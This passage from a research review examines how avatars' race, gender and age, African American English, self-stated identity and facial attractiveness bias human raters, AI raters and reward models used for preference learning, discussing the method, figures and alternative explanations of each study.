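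Another possibility is that no stereotype reversed. People can know a stereotype without believing it. According to the University of Georgia article, the researchers asked participants about "common stereotypes", so a participant might have answered with what most people think. But Davis describes the answers as participants' own feelings, which counts against this explanation.

The third is that the avatar changed the negotiation. The bot always followed the same program, but participants chose what to say to it, and Davis and colleagues found some evidence of more favourable negotiating behaviour with the Black bot. Hale, Schweitzer and Gratch (2024), in *Pitfalls of Embodiment in Human-Agent Experiment Design*, found that giving a negotiating agent an apparently male body changed how people valued their results. Women did worse and men did better than against an agent with no body. People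 who negotiated with the Black bot may have got a deal they liked more and credited the bot for it. The random bonus in Han and colleagues' game shows how strongly a good outcome can raise a competence rating.

This third explanation seems the most important for preference ratings, because a rater usually judges a finished response. To test it, researchers could show participants the same transcript with each of the three avatars. If the Black bot still scored highest, the face itself would be the cause of the difference.

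### Other evidence on race

In *Skin-Deep Bias*, Lau, Stark and colleagues (2026) had 215 people take part in a short spoken job interview with one of four photorealistic avatars. The avatars were a Black man, a Black woman, a white man and a white woman, all with the same voice settings. Every participant was rejected, but they rated how much they trusted the interviewer before learning this. Trust was high in every condition, whether or not the avatar shared the participant's race or gender.

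After the rejection, which was worded the same for everyone, participants whose avatar interviewer was of another race perceived more ethnic bias. Those who shared only race or only gender with the avatar judged the process less fair than those who shared both or neither. A simple preference for one's own group would not explain this pattern.

The same face may therefore draw different reactions from different people. However, differences between the conversations may have contributed, because the interviewer was a language model that adapted its replies. Differences between the individual faces may also have contributed, because each combination of race and sex had only one avatar.

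*Hi. I'm Molly, Your Virtual Interviewer!* (2024), an older interview experiment, used avatars of different races and genders that spoke the same dialogue in the same accent and nodded and smiled in the same way. Lau and colleagues report that it found no overall effect of the avatar's race or gender. It did not test whether a match between avatar and participant mattered, so it doesn't contradict their result.

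*Computational Cognitive Modeling to understand the effects of Racializing AI* (2025) reports the opposite result from the sales bot study. People played a game in which they cooperated with an AI agent that had been given racial cues, and in a survey afterwards, every demographic group favoured the agents presented as white. This result is compatible with expectancy violation, since an unfamiliar partner may impress people in one game and not in another, but it means a company can't assume that a Black avatar will raise its ratings.

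### A man or a woman explaining gene therapy

The closest match to the human gender stereotype comes from a study in Germany. Baake, Schmitt and Metag (2025), in *Balancing realism and trustworthiness*, showed 491 people a one-minute video in which an AI-generated presenter explained research on treating colour blindness with gene therapy. The script was always the same, but the presenter was either a man or a woman and looked either fairly realistic or like a cartoon.

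Participants rated the male presenters higher on expertise than the female ones. The gap was about 0.3 standard deviations, and the presenter's gender explained 1.9% of the variation in ratings. Ratings of integrity and benevolence did not differ significantly by gender. Much of the expertise gap seems to come from the cartoon versions, where the man averaged 3.91 out of 5 and the woman 3.44, although the difference between cartoon and realistic presenters was uncertain (p = 0.061).

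A stereotype about women in science would produce this pattern, and the lack-of-fit model from the hiring research would predict it. But the voices could also explain it. Baake and colleagues used the same synthetic voice for the man and the woman at each level of realism to keep the sound constant. If that voice sounded male, the woman would have seemed odd and might have been rated lower for it. They also used only one video of each kind, and they acknowledge that small differences in attractiveness or smoothness of animation could have affected the ratings.

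Participants weren't told that the presenter was artificial until after they had rated it, so some may have thought they were judging a real person. An ordinary human stereotype would be less surprising in that case than in ratings of an assistant that everyone knows is software.

Reina, Guidi and Parlangeli (2026), in *The design of neutrality*, addressed the problem of single faces by using three masculine, three feminine and three neutral ones. All 359 participants rated all nine faces on traits including agency, which covered behaviors such as making important decisions and acting as a leader. The avatar's gender had no significant effect on agency, likeability or any other measure.

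Reina and colleagues suggest that the gender cues were too subtle, because the faces lacked the hair, make-up and clothes that usually signal gender. With only three faces per category, the study could also have missed a modest difference. Ratings varied more with the rater's gender than with the type of face. On the seven-point agency scale, men gave the avatars an average of 4.52, women 4.41 and non-binary participants 3.26, regardless of the type of face shown.

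Opposite reactions can also cancel out in an overall average. In *Effectiveness of Humanized AI Avatars and Messenger Gender for Dental Postprocedure Instructions*, people watched an avatar explain how to care for their teeth after treatment and said how likely they were to comply. The avatar's gender made no difference overall. But women averaged 6.69 for the male avatar and 6.37 for the female one, while men leaned slightly the other way, averaging 6.10 for the male avatar and 6.28 for the female one.

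The difference between men's and women's reactions was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04), so it may not replicate, although men and women also reacted differently in Kaplan's essay experiment.

### Young Dave and old Dave

Age has received less attention. In *Bits and Biases*, Macieira, Costa Pinto and colleagues (2025) showed people a recorded chat in which a bot called Dave recommended a wireless mouse. The text was always the same, but Dave's picture showed either a young or an older man. The first study used illustrations and the second used realistic pictures. Each had 202 participants, who rated Dave's competence and warmth on nine-point scales.

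| Picture of Dave | Competence, young | Competence, old | Warmth, young | Warmth, old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 6.57 | 6.49 | 5.94 | 6.01 |
| Realistic picture | 6.68 | 6.27 | 6.20 | 5.63 |

Older people are stereotyped as warm but less competent. Participants' ratings showed no sign of this stereotype with the illustrations. With realistic pictures, they rated young Dave as significantly warmer, contrary to the stereotype. He also scored higher on competence, but that difference was not significant (p = 0.083).

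Macieira and colleagues point out that participants guessed the realistic old Dave was only about 45. He may not have looked old enough to trigger the stereotype, but that doesn't explain why the younger man seemed warmer. The illustrated old Dave looked about 59 and produced no difference.

A halo effect is a simpler explanation. Young Dave scored higher on both traits, whereas the age stereotype should have raised one rating and lowered the other. The young man in the realistic picture may have been better looking or had a nicer smile. Kaufmann and colleagues used software to age a single face in their hiring experiment, but Macieira and colleagues used pictures of two different men, so their results can't separate the effect of age from that of the men's other differences.

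The competence result also doesn't rule out an effect. The gap was about a quarter of a standard deviation, similar to the gender gaps in the other avatar studies, and an experiment of this size would detect a true effect that large only about 40% of the time.

### Voices and tasks

The evidence on voices is just as mixed. Reina and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Goodman and Mayhorn in which people trusted female-sounding assistants more than male-sounding ones, particularly for critical health information such as medication instructions. They also describe a 2021 experiment in which the gender of a small robot's voice made no significant difference to people's attitudes, perhaps because the robot didn't look very human. In another experiment, with 400 participants, people generally found male humanoid robots more credible than female ones when the robots talked about gender inequality.

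Some of these differences probably depend on the task. Reina and colleagues cite a study in Singapore in which 198 people felt more comfortable with a masculine robot doing security work and a feminine one doing the cleaning. This is an example of the lack-of-fit model, which could also explain why a male avatar did better at presenting genetics. It doesn't explain Han and colleagues' result, because people tend to associate management with men, but participants in that study preferred the feminine faces.

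These studies suggest that changing an assistant's face can shift its ratings by 0.2 or 0.3 standard deviations, but stereotypes about people are a poor predictor of the direction. Male avatars did better in one experiment, feminine ones did better in another, and neither did in a third. Some of this inconsistency may reflect real differences between tasks and raters. Some probably comes from experiments that used only one face for each group, because the effect of a pleasant or unpleasant face could then be mistaken for an effect of gender, race or age.

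### Rating the assistant or rating its answer

Participants in nearly all of these experiments rated the agent, judging how competent the manager seemed, how expert the presenter was or how warm Dave appeared. A preference rater judges how good an answer is, or which of two answers is better. An agent's appearance can affect the first kind of judgment without affecting the second. Someone might think a young Dave friendlier than an old one and still consider the advice about the mouse equally good.

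The dental study comes a little closer to measuring how people rate the quality of instructions, because participants said whether they would follow them. But intending to follow instructions is not the same as rating them highly, since people may follow sensible instructions from a presenter they dislike, or ignore good ones because they are busy.

No one appears to have published an experiment in which human raters see the same model-written text under different faces, names or voices and score the text itself. This gap is surprising because a company that collects preference ratings already has the responses, raters and interface, and would only need to add a portrait.

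The closest evidence concerns voices and AI raters. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) compares judgments of the same content in different forms, and one of its tests played 60 clips to AI models in several synthetic voices. With the standard voice, Gemini 3.6 Flash scored the clips about 3.5 points higher than human raters did. With a higher-pitched voice called Serena, the gap was 9.5 points. Qwen 3.5 Omni Flash's gap also grew, from 11.8 points to 15.6. The AI scores also tended to track the human ones less closely for Serena, but 30 prompts were too few to distinguish the individual voices from the standard one on this measure. It is too early to say that a voice biases AI raters, and the test provides little evidence about whether people would react the same way.

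The effect on agents is best treated as a rough upper limit for human raters. If a face changed an answer's score by the full 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations, raters would prefer the answer with the favoured face to an equally good one about 56 to 58% of the time. The true figure is probably lower, since photographs barely changed how students rated Pat Smith's qualifications. However, an answer can be harder to judge than a list of qualifications.

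A direct test would need several faces for each group, so that no single portrait could produce the result, and a condition with no face. Raters should also score accuracy and overall preference separately. If the face changed only the overall preference, raters would be rewarding an assistant they liked. A change in the accuracy score for identical text would clearly show that their impression of the face had carried over into their judgment of accuracy.

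## AI answers in a dialect and prompts that state the user's group

Raters can form an impression of a speaker from wording alone. In African American English, "She be working late" means she regularly works late. *Finding A Voice* (Finch, Paek and colleagues, 2025) lists other features, such as "He walk to school" and "I don't know nothing about that". An estimated 80% of African Americans speak this variety. Some of its speakers aren't Black, but a reader who recognises the grammar will probably imagine a Black speaker.

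Dialect can act as an identity cue in any task where people label text, even without a portrait or special interface. It is also harder to hide than a photograph on a rating screen, because a company would have to rewrite the response to remove it.

### Telling people a tweet's dialect

The early evidence comes from people who labelled tweets as offensive. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, estimated the dialect of tweets in two large labelled collections. Tweets closer to African American English were more likely to be labelled "offensive" in one collection (a correlation of 0.42) and "abusive" in the other (0.35). Software trained on the first collection flagged 46% of inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9% of those in English typical of white users.

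These correlations don't show that the dialect caused the labels, because the tweets may have differed in content too. Sap and colleagues therefore ran an experiment with 1,351 tweets. One group of people saw only the tweet. A second group also saw its likely dialect and were told to treat this as a hint about the author's race. A third group had to consider the author's likely race. Five people in each group labelled each tweet. The table shows how often they called a tweet in African American English offensive.

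| What the labellers knew | Could offend someone | Offensive to the labeller |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

Both kinds of information significantly reduced ratings of whether a tweet could offend someone, but only information about race significantly reduced ratings of personal offence. The drop from 42.5% to 33.1% is about 0.4 in log-odds, twice the effect of a cue that moves an even split to 55–45.

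The dialect label worked because it gave labellers useful information, whereas Rohner and colleagues' warning about attractive job applicants, which did not work, was an instruction to ignore something. Some words are insults when outsiders use them but ordinary among speakers of African American English, so a labeller who knows which dialect a tweet is in can read it more accurately.

Sap and colleagues acknowledge that the labellers may just have wanted to avoid looking prejudiced. A study could test this by including tweets that speakers of the dialect themselves find offensive. Labellers who had understood the dialect better should still flag those tweets, while labellers trying to look fair might not.

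The experiment also doesn't measure how much a tweet's dialect worsens its label, because it changed what labellers knew about the author and kept the tweet the same. It does show that the label depends partly on what the labeller believes about the author. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) takes this as evidence that part of the problem lies in the labelling and not in the text, which seems right.

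About 75% of the labellers were white, but *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found no significant difference between white and Black raters in how offensive they found tweets in African American English. Conservative raters and those with more traditional values gave higher offensiveness ratings, but the associations were weak, at about 0.14. Recruiting raters of different races may therefore change the ratings less than a company would hope.

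AI raters may instead judge a dialect more harshly when it is labeled. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) gave three language models 2,019 tweets in African American English and standard English versions with the same intent. The models scored the tweets from 1 to 5 on traits such as intelligence and politeness, and gave the African American English versions worse scores. The gap grew when a model saw both versions together, and grew further when the prompt named the dialects.

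By contrast, Sap and colleagues found that naming the dialect helped, and in Bohnet and colleagues' hiring experiment, people relied less on stereotypes when they compared candidates. The side-by-side increase was less consistent in other versions of Llama, one of the models. Still, a company that adds dialect labels to its rating instructions should check how the labels affect its AI raters as well as its human ones.

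### An assistant that talks like its user

*Not Like Us, Hunty* (Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues, 2025) tested how people react when an AI assistant uses their own variety of English. The researchers recruited 498 Black Americans who spoke African American English and 487 LGBTQ+ people who used queer slang, and expected both groups to prefer an assistant that talked like them.

Participants watched two short videos and answered ten difficult questions about each, such as how many bounce passes the basketball players made. For each question, they read the opening of an assistant's answer and decided whether to use that answer, which they never saw, or work the question out themselves. One assistant wrote in standard English ("Of course, I think it's…"), and the other wrote in African American English ("Fa sho, I feel like it's…") or queer slang ("Yasss queen! I would lean it's…"), depending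 on the participant's group. Everyone used both assistants, one for each video, in varying order.

The numerical results cover the 399 African American English speakers and 406 queer slang speakers who recognised the variety the assistant used. In the table, positive numbers favour standard English, and d is the difference measured in standard deviations.

| Advantage of the standard English assistant | African American English speakers | Queer slang speakers |
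|---|---|---|
| How often they used its answer | 3.5 points | 2.5 points (not significant) |
| Trust | d = 0.19 | d = −0.03 (not significant) |
| Satisfaction | d = 0.20 | d = 0.07 (not significant) |
| Less frustration | d = 0.22 | d = 0.25 |
| Feeling of a social presence | d = −0.06 (not significant) | d = −0.23 |
| Share who preferred it overall | 70% | 50% |

African American English speakers used the standard English assistant's answers slightly more often than the other assistant's (72.0% versus 68.4% of the time), but the overall choice between the two was lopsided. A 70–30 split among preference raters would give the preferred response a lead of nearly 150 Elo points, about four times the lead from a 55–45 split.

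The ratings of each assistant would not have predicted such a large majority, since a d of 0.19 for trust implies that only about 57 or 58% of people trusted the standard English assistant more. This fits the worry that a direct comparison amplifies an obvious cue, especially when people have to choose one assistant. It doesn't prove it, because preference is different from trust and people may have chosen for reasons the other questions didn't cover.

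Queer slang speakers were evenly split, but some had strong reactions that a company would miss if it looked only at the win rate. The group felt more social presence from the assistant that used slang but also found it more frustrating. Of the comments people wrote to explain their choice, Basoah and colleagues classified about 32% as expressing positive emotions about the slang. One person enjoyed being called "diva". Others thought the slang was excessive or mocking.

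All of these results concern the assistant's manner, because participants had no answers to judge. Complete responses would give raters more information but would also contain far more of the dialect than an opening of a few words.

### Stereotype, mimicry or readability

The African American English speakers' preference for standard English could come from a stereotype. People can absorb society's low opinion of their own dialect, and one participant wrote that the standard English assistant "sounds like an intelligent being" while the other didn't seem to know proper English. But Basoah and colleagues classified only 1.6% of the comments as calling the dialect improper.

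They think participants preferred standard English mainly because the model couldn't use African American English naturally or respectfully. Some people found it insulting for software to imitate Black speech, particularly if the programmers weren't Black. But only about 3.4% of comments called the dialect unnatural, 2.6% treated it as a joke and 1.4% called it disrespectful.

Far more comments praised the standard English assistant as comprehensible (15.6%) or suitably formal (11.6%). The "comprehensible" figure does not clearly support readability as the explanation, because the category also covered comments that the assistant seemed educated and confident, which are much closer to a stereotype. Few speakers of African American English probably struggled to read "Fa sho".

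The raters' comments can't show whether a stereotype influenced their ratings. In Nisbett and Wilson's study, students were wrong about why they liked an instructor's looks, and a rater influenced by a stereotype would probably write that the other assistant sounded more professional.

Some of the preference may also come from how Basoah and colleagues translated the openings. One standard English opening was "I'd be happy to help you with that, I believe it's…", while one in African American English was "I'm wit it, think it's…", which is shorter and less courteous. The queer slang versions changed only the greeting and kept phrases such as "I believe it's" in standard English. This could be one reason African American English reduced trust and queer slang did not. Basoah and colleagues suggest other reasons, including that people often grow up speaking African American English with their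 families but usually learn queer slang later.

An experiment by Finch and colleagues helps separate these explanations. They took 100 written conversations in which the chatbot played roles such as a doctor or teacher, and had language models rewrite its lines with a low, medium or high amount of African American English. Twelve university students who regularly used the dialect rated the written versions on five-point scales. The standard English version scored highest on every characteristic, by especially wide margins for trustworthiness and suitability for the role. Ratings generally fell as the amount of dialect rose.

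The heaviest dialect versions differed from the others mostly in respelling words to imitate pronunciation. Finch and colleagues think this made them seem exaggerated and offensive. These versions also preserved the original meaning less well, so some of the lower ratings may reflect worse content.

Eight students then rated spoken versions, with quite different results. A chatbot with an African American voice and standard English wording scored higher than one with a standard American voice on all the main characteristics. With a little dialect added, the African American voice still scored higher than the standard baseline on warmth, similarity to the listener and willingness to use the chatbot. Heavy dialect again scored poorly.

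Exaggerated imitation and an expectation that written advice from a doctor or software will be in standard English fit these results better than a lower opinion of chatbots that seem Black, which should have reduced the voice's scores too. Ease of understanding can't explain why raters preferred the African American voice, because it was slightly less clear. But with eight listeners and one recording per voice, raters may just have liked that particular speaker.

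In both experiments the raters belonged to the group that the dialect signalled, but most preference raters would not. Raters from outside the group might be less offended by the imitation, but they would find the dialect harder to read and might be more likely to hold a stereotype about it. The 70% figure is therefore not a good estimate for raters in general, and the true figure could be higher or lower.

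Raters can prefer standard English without making a mistake, just as they can prefer attractive faces in pictures. Marking the same advice as less accurate because of its dialect would be a mistake, but neither experiment tested for this using complete answers with identical content.

### Reward models and translated text

Reward models can be tested more precisely, because researchers can give them two versions of the same text thousands of times. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models this way. They took 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse response, and used software to translate all the text into African American English. The software applied grammar rules, such as dropping "is", and then changed spellings to reflect pronunciation.

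The models gave the better response a higher score about 78% of the time on the original text and about 74% of the time on the translated text. Accuracy dropped by 1 to 7 percentage points for all 17 models, and the drop was statistically significant for 12. In one example, the prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN. A model scored the refusal higher when the text was in standard English, but scored an answer that gave a PIN higher when the text was in African American English.

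Both responses in this test were in the same dialect, so the lower accuracy shows that the models were worse at telling good responses from bad ones in African American English, not that they penalised the dialect. This is still a problem for people who use it.

Mire and colleagues compared the scores of standard and dialect versions of the same response. All 17 models scored the standard version higher on average, with effects from d = 0.44 to d = 1.03. These effects roughly correspond to the standard version scoring higher in 67% to 85% of comparisons.

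The models did not do the same with text that people wrote, which weakens this evidence of bias. Mire and colleagues also used 2,365 human-written pairs, most of them the same tweets and standard English rewrites that Kondapally and colleagues used. Six models scored the standard English versions higher, and 11 scored the African American English versions higher. The differences were significant for all six models in the first group and nine of the 11 in the second. The effects ranged from 0.34 in favour of standard English to 0.65 in favour of African American English.

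Most of the human-written pairs are tweets, which look little like chatbot responses, and Mire and colleagues had to score them with an empty prompt. They therefore consider the translated data more relevant. But speakers of African American English had rated the spelling software's output only 3.01 out of 5 for naturalness, so the models may have given lower scores to awkward or misspelled text in that data rather than to the dialect itself.

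Results from the two datasets further support this suspicion. In the software-translated pairs, the original text is in standard English, while in the human-written pairs it is in African American English and someone rewrote it in standard English. A model that favoured original text over altered text would lean toward standard English in the first dataset and African American English in the second, as 11 of the 17 models did. This can't be the whole explanation, because the other six leaned toward standard English in both.

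The results therefore support a narrower conclusion than the paper's title suggests. These reward models gave lower scores to African American English produced by software, and were less accurate when scoring it. Whether they penalise the dialect as people write it depends on the model. A fair test would need chatbot responses written by speakers of the dialect, and misspelled standard English for comparison.

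### When the user writes in dialect

A user's dialect can affect ratings even if the assistant always writes in standard English. Mire and colleagues used the translated data to test whether reward models score replies higher when they are in the same dialect as the prompt. The models did so when the prompt was in standard English, but when it was in African American English, all 17 still scored the standard English reply higher, with effects between 0.34 and 0.85.

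Mire and colleagues see this as steering the conversation toward the way white people speak. But the same doubt about awkward translations applies here. Most of Basoah and colleagues' African American English speakers also preferred a standard English assistant, so a reward model that favours standard replies may be predicting what many of these users want, though it would still be wrong about the other 30%.

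In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) had ten reward models score the same correct answer to a reasoning problem, with the problem written in either standard or African American English. Eight models showed a statistically significant difference overall, but its direction depended on the task. On average, scores were higher with standard English for algorithm problems and with African American English for logic and planning problems, and did not differ significantly for mathematics. All the effects were small (d ≤ 0.25). They would change which of two responses scored higher only if the user's dialect affected one response's score more than the other's.

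Yang also had reward models score single words as answers to a prompt that asked for the greatest thing ever. Words found only in the dialect texts, such as "wanna", scored higher than words found only in the standard ones, such as "Calculate". Neither word is a natural answer to the prompt, but the result counts against the idea that reward models penalize every dialect word.

There is better evidence that dialect affects how well models solve problems. In Yang's tests of ordinary language models, accuracy fell by 3.1 percentage points when the problems were in African American English. Other alterations, including random changes to the letters, reduced it by at most 1.2 points. Users of the dialect may therefore receive worse answers before any rater sees them.

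### Answers that begin "I am a woman"

A person can also state their group outright. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (Kumar, He and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a reward model's choices changed when sentences such as "I am a woman." or "I am black." were added before the responses. The paper calls these sentences query prefixes, but in that position they describe whoever is answering, much like a name on an essay. The study therefore doesn't directly test what happens when a user mentions their own group in a prompt.

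They used two measures, auto-influence and cross-influence. For auto-influence, the reward model compares two copies of the same answer, each with a different sentence in front. An unbiased model should choose each copy half the time, so the measure is the win rate minus 50%. For cross-influence, the model compares a better answer with a worse one, each with its own sentence in front. The measure is how much the model's accuracy changes compared with having no sentence on either answer.

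Their main example is a reward model that they trained on readers' votes between pairs of comments in a Reddit legal advice forum. When two answers were identical except that one began with "I am a woman.", the model scored that one higher 98.8% of the time. It scored the "woman" version above the "man" version about 90% of the time, and the "black" version above the "white" version about 79% of the time.

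These win rates make the bias look larger than it is. When two answers are otherwise identical, even a tiny difference in score decides the winner, so a small but consistent bias could produce a win rate near 100%. The accuracy results are a better measure of the bias's strength.

| Sentence on the better answer | Sentence on the worse answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 79% |
| None | "I am a woman." | 61% |
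| "I am a woman." | None | 88% |
| "I am a man." | "I am a woman." | 70% |
| "I am a woman." | "I am a man." | 85% |

The bias changed many choices between answers of different quality, and in the worst case it reduced accuracy by 18 percentage points. However, that case compares an answer with a personal statement to one without, and the model also strongly favoured "I am a man." over no statement. Part of the effect probably comes from a general preference for personal statements. The last two rows are a better measure of gender bias because both answers include a personal statement. Moving "woman" from the better answer to the worse one reduced accuracy by 15 points.

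Statements about race had a similar effect. Accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points when only the worse answer began with "I am black" and by about 10 when the better answer began with "I am white" and the worse one with "I am black." On data from a Reddit forum about human resources, one combination of gender statements lowered accuracy to 47%, which is worse than guessing.

The direction also depended on the training data. Models trained on the Reddit forums favoured women over men and tended to favour Black people over white people, the reverse of the usual stereotypes about competence. Models trained on Anthropic's preference data, where a machine wrote the responses, usually favoured having no such statement, which makes sense because a chatbot would not normally say "I am a woman." Among the racial statements, they favoured "white" over "black".

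Kumar and colleagues tested seven base models, whose preferences differed before training on the Reddit data and became similar afterwards. This suggests that the bias came mostly from the preference data, though it doesn't show that the voters themselves favoured women or Black people.

To reduce this bias, they put randomly chosen pairs of these statements before the answers in the training data, making three such versions of each comparison and leaving the preferred answer unchanged. The statements then gave the model little information about which answer was preferred. This greatly reduced their effect on accuracy and brought choices between the groups close to even, with almost no loss of overall accuracy. Training with racial statements also reduced gender bias, and training with gender statements reduced racial bias, but in each case less than training with the matching kind did.

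The method assumes that a person's group never makes an answer better. That is reasonable for a question about a lease, but less so when someone asks what childbirth is like. The method would also be harder to apply to dialect. Adding "I am a woman." to an answer takes a few words of code, while producing the same answer in African American English requires a good translation. If the translations were awkward, the model might learn to ignore bad imitations of the dialect and still penalise the dialect itself.

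## Raters ranking pictures of attractive and unattractive faces

A company can't remove the face from a picture that someone asked for the way it can remove a portrait from beside a text answer. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, by Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), tests whether raters score such pictures higher when the person in them is better looking.

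The researchers recruited 51 people online and analysed the answers of 47. Each participant saw 20 sets of four faces and ranked the faces in each set. The researchers told everyone that all the faces were AI-generated. One group ranked them by "image fidelity/quality" and the other by "aesthetic preference". Fidelity means roughly how realistic and free of defects a picture is. Participants then rated each face from 0 to 100 for attractiveness, trustworthiness and familiarity.

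Each set of four faces had two real photographs from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity pictures, and two faces generated by an AI model trained on that collection.

### Comparing two real photographs

When an image generator draws a face with misaligned eyes, the defect makes the picture worse and the face less attractive. Raters who cared only about defects would still tend to rank attractive faces higher, and so would appear biased.

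The main test avoids this problem by using only the two real photographs in each set. Neither has generation errors, so a rater judging fidelity should have little reason to prefer the better-looking person. Telling participants that every face was AI-generated also helped, because otherwise they might have focused on guessing which faces were real.

For each participant, Mannering and colleagues subtracted the attractiveness rating of the lower-ranked photograph from that of the higher-ranked one, then averaged the differences over all the sets. If attractiveness did not affect the rankings, this average should be close to zero. It was significantly above zero under both the fidelity instruction (p = 0.0018) and the aesthetic instruction (p = 0.0006), and it was larger under the aesthetic instruction than under the fidelity one (p = 0.028).

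The evidence that the wording matters is weaker than the evidence for the bias itself. All three tests were one-sided, meaning they could detect a difference only in the predicted direction. A two-sided test of the wording would give a p-value of about 0.056, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The researchers had a reason to predict the direction, so the one-sided test is defensible, but another study of this size could easily fail to find the difference.

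The p-values also don't show how large the bias was. A small preference that nearly everyone shares can produce the same p-value as a large one that varies from person to person. The paper does not report the average gap in attractiveness ratings.

Participants also tended to rank faces higher if they found them trustworthy, though the evidence for this was weaker. Familiarity made no significant difference. Participants who took longer on the survey showed less attractiveness bias, but this correlation was not significant. With 47 people, a correlation must be at least about 0.3 to reach significance, so a modest link with time could still exist. Even if it does, slower participants might just be more careful people, and giving everyone more time would then not reduce the bias.

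Each participant saw one of five versions of the survey, which together contained 100 pairs of real photographs. With this many faces, a single unusual one is much less likely to explain the result than in many of the chatbot experiments.

### Other explanations for the rankings

The most serious problem is that the same people ranked the faces and then rated their attractiveness. Someone who has just ranked a face first may feel that it must be attractive, much as liking an instructor affected how Nisbett and Wilson's students judged his looks. Mannering and colleagues acknowledge this problem.

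The researchers could use their existing data to test whether question order explains the bias. About nine people saw each version of the survey, so the researchers could replace each person's attractiveness ratings with the average from the other eight. They could also use CelebA-HQ's labels for whether other people found each face attractive. If the bias remained with either measure, question order could not explain it.

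The two photographs in a set may also differ in quality. A publicity portrait can flatter a celebrity and also have better lighting and focus than a snapshot. The researchers confirmed that none of the photographs had a "blurry" label. They also ran an AI-image detector, and in 87 of the 100 sets it rated the generated faces, on average, as more likely to be fake than the photographs. This supports the assumption that the photographs are more realistic than the generated faces, but the main test depends on the two photographs being equally realistic.

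Attractive faces may also look more realistic to people. In Makowski, Te and colleagues' *Too beautiful to be fake*, 145 participants rated 109 photographs of faces, then read that about half were AI-generated and judged which ones were real. All the photographs were real, but participants judged 44% to be fake. Men were more likely to judge a face real if they found it attractive, while women were more likely to judge a face real if they found it either very attractive or very unattractive. Attractiveness explained only about 2% of the variation. Makowski and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people thought the more attractive artificial faces looked less real, so the direction of the effect isn't settled.

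If attractive faces do look more real, some raters in the fidelity group may have tried to answer the question and got it wrong. That would still be a bias, but a different one from ignoring the question and picking the more attractive face.

Finally, participants could not declare a tie, so looks may have mattered mainly when the two photographs seemed equally good. The result is weak evidence about whether an attractive face would make raters overlook a visible defect.

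### A leaderboard built from the rankings

Mannering and colleagues tried to answer that last question with a simulated leaderboard. They treated the real photographs and the generated faces as two teams and used the participants' rankings to decide which won each match. Both teams started with an Elo rating of 1500, and the researchers averaged the final ratings over 10,000 random orderings of the matches.

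In one version, they picked the less attractive photograph and the more attractive generated face from each set. In the other, they did the reverse.

| | Attractive AI faces against less attractive photographs | Attractive photographs against less attractive AI faces |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in average attractiveness | 33.8 points | 9.8 points |
| Elo result, fidelity instruction | AI leads by 117 | AI leads by 3 |
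| Elo result, aesthetic instruction | AI leads by 131 | Photographs lead by 24 |
| Elo result, all participants | AI leads by 124 | Photographs lead by 12 |

A lead of 124 Elo points corresponds to a win rate of about 67%, while the photographs' 12-point lead in the reverse test corresponds to only about 52%.

The attractiveness gap in the reverse test was less than a third as large as in the original test, which may explain why the reverse test appears not to reproduce the effect. Judging by the averages, participants found the generated faces about 12 points more attractive than the photographs overall, so even the better-looking photograph in a set had only a small advantage over the plainer generated face.

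Together, the two tests allow a rough estimate of how much attractiveness and image source each contributed to the Elo lead. If the lead grows linearly with the attractiveness gap, each point of attractiveness adds about 3 Elo points, and a generated face leads an equally attractive photograph by about 19. For participants given the fidelity instruction, that lead is about 29.

This last figure weakens one of the paper's claims. The researchers assume that the photographs have higher fidelity, and conclude that attractive faces can win even when the image is worse. But when attractiveness was equal, participants judging fidelity seem to have slightly preferred the generated faces. They probably didn't notice any defects that attractiveness would have had to outweigh. The simulation shows that attractiveness can decide which picture wins when both seem fine.

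The simulation also chose its pairs using the ratings that participants gave after ranking the faces. If ranking a face first made it seem more attractive, this would exaggerate the 124-point lead.

A real leaderboard compares different generators, so it matters how much their faces differ in attractiveness. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Dennison and colleagues, 2026), 550 US adults rated the attractiveness of 1,374 faces from 1 to 7. The image prompts were for people such as a doctor or a cook and didn't mention looks. The average rating for each of the 23 generators compared was between 0.34 and 2.06 points higher than the average for photographs of real people.

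The gap between the generators with the least and most attractive faces was therefore about 1.7 points, or 29% of the scale. If this scale works like the 0–100 one, that gap would correspond to almost 90 Elo points. Newer generators differ much less from each other. Faces from OpenAI's GPT Image 2 scored 1.81 points higher than photographs, and those from Midjourney v8 scored 1.62 points higher, a difference that would correspond to about 10 Elo points. These conversions are very rough and apply only to prompts for a close-up of a face. A leaderboard also includes landscapes, logos and cartoon animals, which would dilute the effect.

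### Attractiveness in reward models

A reward model trained on rankings like these should learn to give attractive faces higher scores. To test this, Mannering and colleagues used an AI tool to edit 100 photographs from CelebA-HQ, a collection labelled for 40 features such as "young", "wearing hat" and "attractive". For each photograph and feature, they made four versions with that feature alone strengthened or weakened by a random amount, for a total of 16,000 images.

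Seven models then scored every image, most of them using the caption "a photo of a face". The researchers calculated the correlation between each model's scores and the strength of each edit. The paper lists only the five strongest correlations for the two controls. "Attractive" was not among them, so its correlation can be no stronger than the fifth.

| Model | Trained on human preferences, according to the paper | Correlation of score with "attractive" | Feature with the strongest correlation |
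|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | Yes | 0.68 | Attractive |
| PickScore | Yes | 0.64 | Attractive |
| HPSv3 | Yes | 0.52 | Attractive |
| MPS | Yes | 0.49 | Attractive |
| ImageReward | Yes | 0.30 | Narrow eyes (−0.39) |
| LAION-Aesthetics | No | 0.31 at most | Blond hair (0.37) |
| CLIP | No | 0.27 at most | Heavy makeup (−0.33) |

CLIP is a model that measures how well a picture matches a caption. Developers built several of the preference models by training CLIP further on human choices. The strong link with attractiveness appears in those models but not in CLIP, which suggests that the link came from the human choices.

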